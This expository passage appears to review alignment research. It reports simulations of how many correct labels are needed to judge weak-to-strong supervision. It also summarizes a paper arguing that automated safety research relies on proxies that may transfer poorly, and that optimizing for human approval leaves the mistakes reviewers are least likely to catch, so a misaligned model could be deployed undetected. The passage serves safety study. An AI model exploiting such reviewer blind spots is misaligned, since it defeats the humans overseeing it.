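A modest number of correct labels from the real task could help a lot. Li and Cai simulated deciding whether a student would improve on each of several supervisors. For a 10% chance of getting at least one decision wrong, this took 175 correct labels with two unrelated supervisors and 749 with 256 unrelated supervisors. When the supervisors were duplicates for this purpose, about 100 labels were enough, however many supervisors there were. These simulations used linear students and squared error, so the numbers won't carry over directly to language models.

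A random sample can still miss rare questions. If a type of question makes up one in 1,000 items, a sample of 400 will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem for automated safety research. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model is aligned by deploying it and waiting for harm, so they have to use substitutes such as benchmarks and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well a good result on the substitute carries over to the real case, and those judgments may be systematically wrong. The paper also argues that optimizing research for human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but here a developer might deploy a misaligned model before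 anyone found them.
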